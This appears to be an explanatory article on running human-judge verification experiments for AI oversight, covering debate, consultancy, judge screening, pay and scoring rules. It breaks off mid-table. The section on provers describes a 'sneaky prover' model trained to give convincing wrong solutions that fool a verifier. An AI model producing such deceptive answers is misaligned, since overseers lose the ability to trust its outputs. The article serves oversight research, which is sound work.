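# Recruiting, Training, Paying and Giving Feedback to Human Judges in AI Verification Experiments

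## What a verification experiment measures and whom its judges represent

A verification experiment tests whether people can tell an AI system's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A researcher shows a person, called the judge, a question and an AI system's answer, asks whether the answer is right, and compares the judge's verdict with the correct answer, which the judge has not seen. The AI system's answer can be presented in different output formats, such as a step-by-step solution, an argument with quotations, or the transcript of a debate. Researchers usually run these experiments to find out which format makes mistakes easiest to catch.

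Verification experiments are part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers train many models on human ratings of their outputs. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training will produce models that merely sound truthful.

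### One trial from the judge's side

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a trial from an experiment at the AI company OpenAI. After pressing Start, the judge has 45 seconds to assess a model's solution to a word problem. In the problem, a pink frog weighs 50 pounds, the same as a blue beetle or a green toad, 10 pounds less than a yellow snake and 20 pounds more than a red bird. The task is to find the total weight of a 20-pound container with one of each animal inside. The solution works out each weight, adds them up and arrives at 260 pounds, but it also includes the odd statement that the frog is a green toad.

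The instructions ask judges to forgive clumsy language and attend to the mathematics. They forbid calculators, scratch paper and outside help, and they tell a judge who runs out of time to guess. The judge clicks True or False and moves on without learning whether the verdict was right. (It should have been True.)

Scoring that click requires somebody who knows the truth, and in the situations that worry researchers most, nobody does. Experimenters therefore pick tasks whose answers are already known. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The model's ability lies between that of the judges, who cannot do the task reliably alone, and that of experts, who can. The experts, or an answer key in their place, mark the results only at the end. It is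 just as important that the judges don't know the answer. Someone who can work it out alone doesn't need the supporting text, so researchers learn little about the format from that person's verdict.

### Two recurring tasks

The grade-school maths problems come from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 introduced by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil could solve any of them, so only the time limit and the ban on scratch paper keep an adult judge from solving them independently. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), one contractor wrote each problem and another solved it to build the answer key, and the problem was included if their answers matched.

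Michael and colleagues put the judge at a different disadvantage by hiding the story that the questions were about. They took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions on stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A majority vote decided the correct option, and most of the voters were annotators who had read the full text without a time limit. Other annotators had 45 seconds to search the text and pick an answer, and on half the questions most of them chose wrongly. Michael and colleagues used questions from this harder half and had the judge choose between the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. Their stories were science fiction, so general knowledge hardly helped. In 91% of debates, the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer.

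Neither answer key is perfect. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of problems have serious errors, but judges can be misgraded even when the key is right. OpenAI's judges had to assess the whole solution, while the grading software compared only the final number. Some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and a judge who spots the flaw and correctly clicks False is marked wrong. For the QuALITY questions in their debates, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time.

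### Provers, debates and consultancies

An experiment also needs wrong answers, preferably convincing ones. To produce them, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small AI model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model to convince the verifier. The larger model was rewarded for convincing it with correct solutions when playing the "helpful prover" and with incorrect ones when playing the "sneaky prover". One sneaky solution from late in training calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gives the quotient as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and gets the wrong price.

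In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge. Under the rules that Michael and colleagues used, the judge reads the question and both options and states a starting probability. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the debaters and judge take turns. A debater has 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 may be quotations from the story, which is hidden from the judge. The software highlights these quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine. The judge can ask questions and decides when the debate ends.

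In consultancy, a single expert argues without an opponent for one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. The expert responds to the judge's questions and has twice as much space per turn as a debater. Other researchers use the same names for simpler procedures. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three statements of at most 100 words and showed the judge the finished transcript.

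Choosing even odds for consultancy matters because an AI system in ordinary use may be right far more than half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also uses even odds. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI system argues for whichever answer it favours. *Confirmation bias* (2025) noted that debate's advantage over consultancy had come from experiments with even odds. It could not cite a public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy.

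### Completeness, soundness and balanced accuracy

A checkable format should have two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Completeness means that the judge accepts correct answers, and soundness means that the judge rejects incorrect ones, however cleverly constructed. In the strict version that Kirchner and colleagues begin with, the helpful prover must give a correct solution to every problem, and the verifier must accept it. The verifier must also reject every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model family could produce.

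*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) objects to requiring that the prover always be right, because a model can fail some problems and still give easily checked solutions to the rest. The objection also applies to experiments with human judges, where completeness only makes sense as a measure of how judges treat correct answers.

People also make mistakes while checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) restates both properties as a low probability of accepting a false claim and a high probability of accepting a true one. In its model, each additional check helps catch false claims but also adds a chance that the person will mistakenly reject a true one. The number of checks that meets both targets depends on the checker's effort, mental load, expertise and fatigue. The paper's simulations used only AI models,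 so they provide no estimates of these quantities for people.

In an experiment, the share of correct answers that judges accept estimates completeness, and the share of incorrect answers that they reject estimates soundness. The estimate of soundness is the shakier one. It covers the wrong answers that the researcher happened to show, and the definition covers any that a prover could devise. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares, a formula that *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* (2026) sets out for scoring people and models alike:

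Balanced accuracy = ½ × (correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers + incorrect answers rejected ÷ all incorrect answers)

A judge who accepts everything scores 50%, as does one who tosses a coin. Suppose that judges see 200 answers in each of two formats, 140 correct and 60 incorrect:

| | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
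| Format A | 133 of 140 (95%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 70% |
| Format B | 112 of 140 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80% |

Plain accuracy ranks the formats equal, although judges let through nearly three times as many wrong answers in format A.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real judges. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, 30% of which were wrong. Some judges had the full article, some had three retrieved passages, and some had an AI-written explanation. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation, with no statistically significant difference. But judges with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the details when only 70% were right. The published accuracy and acceptance rates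 imply that these judges rejected only about 40% of the wrong details, compared with roughly 74% for judges with the article and 81% for those with the passages. This puts balanced accuracy at about 69% with the explanation and about 82% in each of the other two groups.

Two formats can also have the same balanced accuracy while their judges make different mistakes. When half the answers are wrong, balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports such a tie. Judges of difficult science and maths answers reached 60.4% accuracy both when they saw the model's full reasoning and when they saw arguments for and against the answer. But they accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with the full reasoning and 46.9% with the two-sided arguments. Each figure rests on about a hundred verdicts, so chance could account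 for the gap, but a reader who saw only the accuracies would not know there was one. Debates over two options don't have this problem, because a judge who picks the wrong answer also rejects the right one.

### Why the number does not belong to the format alone

Measured checkability is how well a given group of judges separates correct from incorrect answers in a given format, under stated conditions. Results often circulate without the group and the conditions, as if a format had a checkability of its own. That would do little harm if better judges raised every format by the same amount, since the ranking would survive. Palod and colleagues asked judges how familiar each problem was, and the ranking did not survive. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts:

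| What the judge saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Full reasoning | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

From left to right across the columns, the bare answer goes from the best format to the worst. The left-hand figures deserve less weight than the others because judges chose their own columns and the researchers deliberately recruited people who would find most of the problems too hard. Still, an experimenter who recruited physics graduates could easily recommend a different format from one who recruited school leavers.

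In a small study, a single recruit can substantially change the measured benefit of assistance. Bowman and colleagues had five participants on each of two tasks and excluded one from each analysis because that person's unaided accuracy was far above the rest: 84% against 57% on specialised exam questions, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY questions under a time limit. The exclusions were reasonable, since someone that good no longer needs the model's help.

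Payment and practice belong in the description for the same reason. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct verdict so that people would engage with the explanations, while OpenAI's judges earned the same whatever they answered. An explanation that nobody reads can neither help nor mislead, so the payment rule probably matters most for formats with a lot of text. Repeat judges in the New York University study by Michael and colleagues reached 84% accuracy on debates between people, while first-time judges in the study by Carro and colleagues reached 57.6% on debates between AI models. Neither figure measures the checkability of debate, and the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of practice, because the questions and the rules also differed.

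### Three people a judge may stand for

The right judges, pay and amount of practice depend on whose verdicts the experiment is supposed to predict.

Judges can represent ordinary users who are meeting the format for the first time. Zhang and colleagues observe that someone deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. To represent such users, a researcher should recruit people with similar knowledge, explain no more than a product would, and count only the first few verdicts. Judges should not get feedback on their verdicts, because after a few corrections they are no longer newcomers. Carro and colleagues came closest to this design. Each participant judged a single debate or consultancy, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real gain but still not far above chance,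 while consultancy barely changed it. Researchers still need to choose the population carefully. Irons and colleagues warn that their recruits from the general public had little stake in the data, and that professional curators might be less ready to accept an AI system's explanation.

A paid annotator who labels training data for months is a different sort of judge. The annotator's verdicts become the model's reward, so training encourages any flaw that annotators repeatedly miss. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of this arrangement, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate would give a weaker judge better reward labels. Researchers studying annotators should hire and train people as a labelling company would, and keep them long enough to become both skilled and bored. They should also limit feedback. The company wants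 labels because nobody knows the true answer for most of an annotator's real work, so corrections can come only from occasional test items.

The ideal judge has fully adapted to the AI system's strategies and exists only in theory. Kirchner and colleagues describe a game in which the verifier commits to a way of judging and the provers then choose their best replies. The players are at a Stackelberg equilibrium when no player can gain by changing strategy. The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold, provided the provers can use any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. This is because the sneaky prover would switch to any wrong solution that could get past the verifier.

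Human judges can only approach this condition. Getting close requires capable people, many sessions, opponents who keep looking for new tricks, and feedback after every verdict on whether it was correct. Michael and colleagues gave their judges immediate feedback, hoping to get as close to equilibrium play as limited data allowed. They added that a deployed debate system might be unable to give such feedback. High accuracy among judges who received it is evidence of what debate can achieve between experienced players, but it doesn't reliably show how well a newcomer would judge.

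## Recruiting, screening and training judges

Researchers recruit judges from roughly three sources: open online platforms, companies that supply and manage workers, and universities or professions whose members already know something about the task. The source affects how much a researcher knows about each judge and how long the judge is likely to stay. Screening and training also change the group, and some kinds of screening raise reported accuracy without making anyone better at checking answers.

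### Where judges come from

On an open platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, people pick short paid tasks from a list. The researcher can filter them by country, language or the share of their past work that clients approved. These filters give little information about how well someone reasons or how hard they will try, and adding a preliminary test drives people away. *Confirmation bias* planned to admit only Prolific users who had taken a test of logical reasoning and had no professional experience of medicine or law, but dropped this plan after a pilot with 20 participants because so many people quit around the test. The study then admitted any British user with a computer and a 97% approval rate, and moved the reasoning tests to the end.

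A managed contractor recruits judges for the researcher. Bowman and colleagues left qualification, training and payment to Surge AI, a data-labelling company that paid at least $20 an hour. The judges worked through hundreds of questions and each sent back several pages of comments. However, the company's vetting is private, so another team cannot repeat it. On freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, which some debate researchers have used alongside Mechanical Turk, the researcher hires individuals directly and can give each one a trial task.

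Researchers know the background of the students and specialists they recruit, and can often bring them into one room. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check court filings during a four-hour session. The researchers could teach everyone the same rules and answer questions on the spot. But the students stood in for court staff, who often have months of experience with such cases.

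### Recruiting for a belief

Platform filters and surveys also let a researcher choose judges by their beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* sought people with firm views on COVID-19. It started with 39,736 eligible Prolific users, collected 650 survey responses, shortlisted 158 people and chose 68. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

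The judges assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks. Each judge gave an initial verdict, questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the AI systems made their arguments:

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
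| Mainstream views | 63.4 → 55.9 | 64.2 → 71.1 |
| Sceptical views | 59.3 → 64.3 | 62.0 → 69.0 |
| All | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |

Mainstream and sceptical judges did about equally well after debates. Consultancy misled the mainstream judges and helped the sceptics, so debate's lead was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, and the latter is not statistically significant. If the researchers had recruited only sceptics, they would have found no clear advantage for debate. The overall lead of ten points applies to an even mix of the two groups, which is not the mix in the general population. Chance might explain part of the difference between the groups, because a direct test of whether belief changed the effect of the format gave p = 0.136.

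The two formats also had different judges. All 68 people took part in consultancies, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Such people would probably do better in any format. This selection seems to explain little of the result, since judges' initial verdicts were only 1.8 points more accurate in debates than in consultancies. But the chosen judges may also have read the AI systems' arguments more carefully, which would not show up in their initial verdicts. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would settle most of this doubt, although they had also had more practice by the time of the debates.

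### From thirty recruits to twenty-one judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how judges were prepared. As in the study by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, but here AI models did all the arguing. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, testing each as a finished transcript and as a live exchange in which the judge could ask questions.

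They hired 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and relied on Pareto to vet their reasoning skills. Everyone earned $35 an hour from the first day of training to the end of the experiment, whatever their verdicts. The preparation had three stages:

| Stage | Material | Correct answers shown? | Number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (one week) | 24 easy questions about magazine articles, six in each format | Yes | 30 |
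| Screening (one week) | 24 hard questions about the stories, six in each format | No | 30, then cut to 21 |
| Calibration practice (one to two hours) | An online game about stating probabilities | – | 21 |
| Main experiment | New hard questions about the stories | No | 21 |

The researchers removed the quarter of workers whose verdicts agreed least with the majority, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated low in quality. A quarter of the 30 workers is seven or eight people, so the explanations alone can have decided only one or two of the nine exclusions. The two criteria ranked the workers similarly. The researchers checked the workers' accuracy only after making the cut, and found that ranking by accuracy would have given nearly the same order as ranking by agreement.

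The judges practiced calibration because they had to state a probability for each answer. A well-calibrated judge is right in about 80% of the cases where they say 80%. The interface accepted probabilities in steps of five percentage points, up to 95%, and did not allow 50%, so every judge had to pick a side. A score on the screen was supposed to encourage honest probabilities, but it confused the judges during training, so the researchers removed it. Instead, they paid the judges their usual hourly rate to play a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

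In the main experiment, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time. The debate and consultancy judges had been recruited by referral, vetted, given two weeks of practice, and kept on after 30% were cut, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would achieve.

### Why the judges never saw the hard answers

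Khan and colleagues chose not to simply keep the most accurate workers, because debate is meant for situations in which nobody has the answers. A supervisor could train judges on easy questions with known answers, but would then have to rely on them for hard questions without known answers. If the researchers had used the answers to the hard questions to teach or choose their judges, the experiment would have depended on information that the supervisor lacks. The training questions were also about magazine articles, so judges couldn't learn from corrections what wrong answers about the stories tended to look like.

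Agreement can replace accuracy only if the majority is usually right. Suppose that a judge is right with probability *p* and the majority is right with probability *c*, and that their mistakes are independent. When there are two options, the judge agrees with the majority if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) = (1 − *c*) + *p*(2*c* − 1)

If the majority is right 90% of the time, a judge with 85% accuracy agrees with it on 78% of questions and a judge with 65% accuracy on 62%, so agreement separates the two. If the majority is right only half the time, both judges agree with it on half the questions, and agreement can't distinguish them. If the majority is right less than half the time, screening by agreement rejects the best judges. This could easily happen on questions where a wrong answer comes with a very persuasive argument, because most judges would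 believe it and the few who did not would look unreliable.

The accuracy check after the cut shows that the majority was reliable enough in this case, but a real supervisor would not have the correct answers needed to run that check. Agreement was also a noisy measure, because the researchers generated a separate transcript for each judge and chose at random which answer each consultant defended. Two equally careful judges could reach different verdicts because only one had a truthful consultant.

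### How luck can look like skill

Suppose 20 judges each assess 25 answers, and each judge has a true accuracy of 60%. Their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 25), or about 9.8 percentage points. A researcher assumes the lowest scorers were careless, drops the bottom five and reports the average of the other 15.

In a sample of 20 from a normal distribution, the lowest five values average about 1.21 standard deviations below the mean. The five dropped judges therefore score around 48%, which looks like guessing and seems to justify dropping them. To balance them, the other 15 must average a third as far above the mean, about 0.40 standard deviations or 4 percentage points, so the researcher reports an accuracy of 64%. No judge is actually better than 60%, and if the 15 assessed another 25 answers, their average would fall back to 60%.

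The solution is to choose judges on one set of answers and measure their accuracy on another. Good luck in the screening set doesn't carry over, but real ability does. The table adds two cases in which the judges' true accuracies differ, with a standard deviation of 5 points around the same 60% average:

| True differences between judges | Answers in the screening set | Average of the 15 on the screening set | Average of the 15 on new answers |
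|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| Standard deviation of 5 points | 25 | 64.4% | 60.9% |
| Standard deviation of 5 points | 100 | 62.8% | 61.4% |

Only about a fifth of the apparent improvement from screening judges on 25 answers is real, even when some judges are better than others. Using more screening answers makes it easier to identify the better judges and reduces the overestimate of their ability.

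Luck can also change the ranking of formats. If the researcher drops judges for low scores in debates and counts the remaining judges' scores from those same debates in the results, the measured accuracy of debate rises by about 4 points and that of the other formats doesn't change. If every judge works with all the formats and the researcher screens on the combined score, luck raises the accuracy of each format by about the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but all the accuracies are too high.

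In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by using only questions and stories that were new to the judges. Screening by agreement alone would not have been enough, because a judge who happens to guess right more often will usually also agree with the majority more often.

### When it is legitimate to leave judges out

Bowman and colleagues had the opposite problem of judges who were too good. They excluded one of the five judges in each task for scoring far above the others without the AI assistant. They believed that one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, but could not completely rule out cheating. They called the result a "real but unavoidable selection effect", because leaving such people out makes it harder to notice when the assistant doesn't help.

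The assistant raised the other participants' accuracy by 18.2 points on the exam questions and by 28.2 points on the reading questions. If the excluded person in each task gained nothing from it, including that person would reduce the average gain by a fifth, to 14.6 and 22.6 points. The assistant would still have helped a great deal, so the main finding holds, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

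Luck played little part in these exclusions. Each participant answered 100 questions without help, so chance would typically move a score by about 5 points, but these two people's scores differed from the others' by 27 and 40 points. Whether the rule is appropriate depends on whom the judges represent. Sandwiching requires judges who cannot do the task alone, so it makes sense to exclude people whose unaided accuracy is above a limit. The researcher can set that limit in advance and apply it to a separate test. The same limit would be unjustified in a study of ordinary users, because some ordinary users are experts.

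The same reasoning applies to weak judges. OpenAI's researchers excluded judges who did no better than chance, which can make sense in an experiment about annotators, because a labelling company would soon dismiss them. An experiment about the public should keep such judges, because the researcher also needs to find out whether a format confuses some people so badly that they guess.

Screening judges on behaviour is easier to defend than screening them on accuracy, especially if the researcher publishes the rules in advance. *Confirmation bias* replaced anyone who spent less than two minutes per question on average or failed more than three comprehension questions. But a minimum time can favour one format over another. A careful judge might need only a minute for a short answer, whereas one who finishes a long debate in a minute has probably skipped most of it.

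### How much judges differ, and what the successful ones did

For their second study, the same researchers hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork. Each had completed a miniature version of the task, and a project manager or the lead researcher had found them punctual, committed and cooperative. Over several weeks they answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Judges who received the suggestions averaged 73% correct, compared with 74% for those who didn't. A separate group of ten people who did the task without any AI help also averaged 73%.

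Scores varied much more in the group that did not see GPT-4's answers, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 and 6 points in the two groups that did. Two of the ten people working without AI scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 other participants. Two more scored 50.0% and 58.3%, lower than 98% of those 106.

Over 48 questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points in judges' scores. Scores within the groups that saw GPT-4's answers varied no more than that, so they are little evidence that some judges were better than others. A judge who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, very close to the group averages. Among the ten judges who worked alone, the spread implies real differences in ability of about 10 points. This figure is rough because the group was tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

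Screening judges by accuracy can fail when most of the AI system's answers are right, because a poor judge can score well by accepting all of them. Screening by agreement between judges has the same problem, since judges who always defer to the AI system also agree with one another. Researchers can identify these judges by using balanced accuracy, on which accepting every answer scores only 50%. They can also include as many wrong answers as right ones in the screening set, or have candidates answer some questions before seeing the AI system's answer.

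The first study gives a closer view of successful checking. Each of 192 Prolific users discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right for three of the four. After these conversations the judges were right 71% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by accepting the direct answers. The researchers then read the 72 conversations in which the judge had reached the right answer although GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong:

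- In 40 of them, the judge had caught the model in contradictions, worked out the answer by combining replies to different questions, or done both.
- In 20, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation.
- In the other 12, the judge had learned nothing useful, seemed to have entered the opposite of the intended answer, already knew the answer, or had asked an outside source.

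So just over half of these successes involved the kind of checking the researchers hoped to see. The tutorial had recommended several of the techniques, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model repeated its claim. The researchers warned that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

They also tried to teach the judges' methods to models. When they gave GPT-3.5 one judge's unusually long conversations to imitate, its accuracy on other questions rose from 75% to 84.9%. They suspected that the length had simply given the model more chances to reconsider. Training a later model, GPT-4o, on 72 recorded web searches by the two best Upwork judges did not make it more accurate.

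General tests of reasoning also did not identify good judges very well. Accuracy correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with a test of logical deduction, and had no significant correlation with the two other tests. Even the correlation with numeracy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. The true relationship may be stronger, because a score based on four questions is mostly luck. On this evidence, a sample of the actual task is a better basis for choosing judges than a numeracy test.

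### Teaching the task

Some people judge badly because they don't know the rules, and screening alone can't fix that. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem among Mechanical Turk workers who argued with each other about difficult questions, with no AI system involved. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The official guidelines were surprisingly intricate. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official does not necessarily live in the city.

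In early trials, many workers rushed through the instructions and misunderstood them. Selecting people who wrote more complex explanations had little effect and greatly reduced the number of workers. Selecting workers by their scores on test questions was also ineffective, because the test taught them nothing. The researchers then combined teaching and selection in a quiz. They introduced one rule at a time, asked a question about it and explained whether the worker's answer was right. Workers who scored too low could repeat the training a limited number of times before the researchers dismissed them.

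Chen and colleagues developed this method through a series of pilots without a randomised comparison, so the size of its benefit is uncertain. Repeat attempts used the same questions in a different order, so a worker could pass by remembering the corrections. To guard against this, they counted a worker's answers on this task only if the worker also answered three further questions correctly.

Worledge and colleagues gave law students 80 minutes of training before they reviewed requests for default judgment, in which a court decides for the plaintiff because the defendant has not responded. The cases concerned debts, and the students had to check seven requirements, such as whether the documents supported the claimed amount. An attorney from the Los Angeles court helped design the training, which included real examples, practice reviews and time for questions. The students then split into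 two groups in separate rooms. One group saw an AI assistant's recommendations with quotations from the case files, and the other had only the files. Because everyone had taken the same course, any difference between the groups should come from the AI assistant.

Each student reviewed 12 cases and received a $100 gift card and dinner, regardless of how accurate their reviews were. The assistant raised average accuracy on the requirements by 5.3 points and cut reviewing time by 26%. For defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, balanced accuracy rose from about 77% to 87%. But only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved such a defect, and the students with the assistant caught nine of them, one more than the students without it.

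The course made the students competent, but they still differed from court staff. Staff spend about four minutes on a case, while the students had up to ten and worked from a checklist. Even without the assistant, the students rejected more flawed cases than the court had. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although the researchers found serious defects in six. Tired and hurried staff might therefore gain more from the assistant than the students did, but they might also check its recommendations less carefully. The researchers have planned a year-long study at the court, which should show how experienced staff use the assistant.

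### Judges who ask a chatbot

An online judge can paste the question into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The experiment then measures the chatbot's accuracy, and a format may appear easy for people to check even though no person checked anything. Hiding the source text offers some protection, because the chatbot needs it too. This protection is weak for the stories Khan and colleagues used, which come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. A judge could find the full text by searching for any sentence quoted in a debate.

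In the Upwork study in *Confirmation bias*, the instructions prohibited ChatGPT and similar systems, and judges had to record their screens while they searched the web. A recording will show a chatbot in the browser but not one on the judge's phone. Somebody also has to watch the recordings, and 106 judges working for 20 minutes on each of 48 questions would produce about 1,700 hours of video.

The researchers built software that turned recordings into written logs, although they wanted the logs for training AI models, not for catching cheats. The first version was unreliable. At best, 37% of the events it logged were correct, and it found no more than 30% of those that had occurred. A later version used an AI model to read web addresses and text from the screen. It seemed much better, but the researchers had not formally measured its accuracy. A log of web addresses would at least make it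 quick to search for visits to known chatbots.

The Prolific study included a puzzle designed to be too hard for GPT-4. The player had to collect stars on a grid and push blocks into place to stay out of sight of two medusas. A correct solution was supposed to indicate that the player was human. Such tests go out of date quickly, and it is not safe to assume that the models of 2026 will fail a puzzle that GPT-4 failed in 2023.

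The study offers little evidence of how common cheating was. In the 72 conversations they read closely, the researchers found one judge who had broken the rules by asking an outside source. The true number could be higher, because secret use of a chatbot would often leave no trace in the conversation, and the researchers did not estimate it. At least one Upwork judge also handed the work to somebody else, which the rules allowed, so the person giving the verdicts was not the one who had passed the trial task.

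Chen and colleagues disabled pasting into text boxes and set minimum lengths for written answers years before chatbots were common. These measures slow copying, but they cannot stop someone from clicking True or False on a chatbot's advice. Having judges work in a supervised room makes chatbot use harder to hide, but it limits the study to a smaller and more local group of judges.

Another safeguard is to give some judges only the question and the possible answers. If they do far better than expected, they may be getting help from elsewhere. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, these judges scored 60%, so most of them were probably not looking up the answers. This check works only if judges are as tempted to cheat on a bare question as on a long transcript, but a judge who has to read 900 words of argument has more reason to want a shortcut.

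## Accuracy bonuses and scoring rules

An accuracy bonus can change an experiment's published figures in three ways. The judge may work harder, for example by reading more closely or running another test. The judge may demand more or less evidence before accepting an answer. And if the experiment asks for a probability, the judge may report a different one even though their belief hasn't changed. Only the extra effort makes the judge better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

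### Stricter judges are not better judges

Suppose a judge looks at 200 answers, half of them correct, and forms one of three impressions of each:

| Judge's impression | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Chance that such an answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sound | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| Slightly doubtful | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Looks wrong | 10 | 65 | 13% |

The judge then has to accept or reject each answer under one of two pay rules:

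| What the judge does | Equal pay | Penalty for wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct answer | $1 | $1 |
| Rejects an incorrect answer | $1 | $1 |
| Rejects a correct answer | $0 | $0 |
| Accepts an incorrect answer | $0 | −$2 |

Under equal pay, the judge earns most by accepting every answer that is more likely correct than not, including the slightly doubtful ones. With the penalty, accepting a slightly doubtful answer loses 20 cents on average (0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $2), while rejecting it earns 40 cents, so the judge starts rejecting these answers. In general, if a wrong acceptance costs *L* dollars and the other payments stay the same, accepting an answer earns more on average than rejecting it only when the chance that it is correct exceeds (1 + *L*) ÷ (2 + *L*), which is 75% for a $2 penalty.

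The penalty cuts the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 35% to 15% and of correct answers from 90% to 60%, so balanced accuracy falls from 77.5% to 72.5%. The large apparent gain in soundness and the drop in balanced accuracy are both misleading, because the judge's impressions are exactly the same under the two rules.

The area under the ROC curve would show this, because it doesn't depend on how confident the judge must be to accept an answer. It measures how often the judge is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. The result is 81% under either rule. To calculate it, the researcher has to know how confident the judge was in each answer, which a plain accept or reject doesn't reveal.

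Unequal payments are sometimes appropriate. A nurse who checks a drug dose has far more to lose from accepting a wrong figure than from querying a correct one. A study meant to predict how often nurses accept wrong figures should copy that imbalance. A study that compares formats should at least use the same payments for all of them. Otherwise, a format might look sounder only because its judges had more to lose.

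### Rules that reward honest probabilities

Asking for confidence raises a new problem, because judges may not report what they believe. A proper scoring rule is meant to solve it by giving the best expected score to an honest report. Two such rules appear in verification experiments. Both depend on *r*, the probability that the judge gave to the answer that turned out to be right:

Logarithmic score = log₂(*r*)

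Quadratic score = 1 − (1 − *r*)²

To see why honesty pays, take a question with two options. The judge believes that option A is right with probability *b* and reports the probability *r* for it. Under the logarithmic rule the expected score is:

*b* log₂(*r*) + (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *r*)

The slope of this expression, as *r* changes, is proportional to (*b* − *r*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *r*)]. It is positive while the report is below the belief and negative once the report is above it, so the expected score peaks when the two are equal. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score simplifies to:

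1 − *b*(1 − *b*) − (*r* − *b*)²

The judge controls only the last term, which is zero for an honest report and reduces the score for any other. The table shows what a judge who believes 80% can expect from different reports:

| Report | Log score if right | Log score if wrong | Expected log score | Quadratic score if right | Quadratic score if wrong | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
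| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
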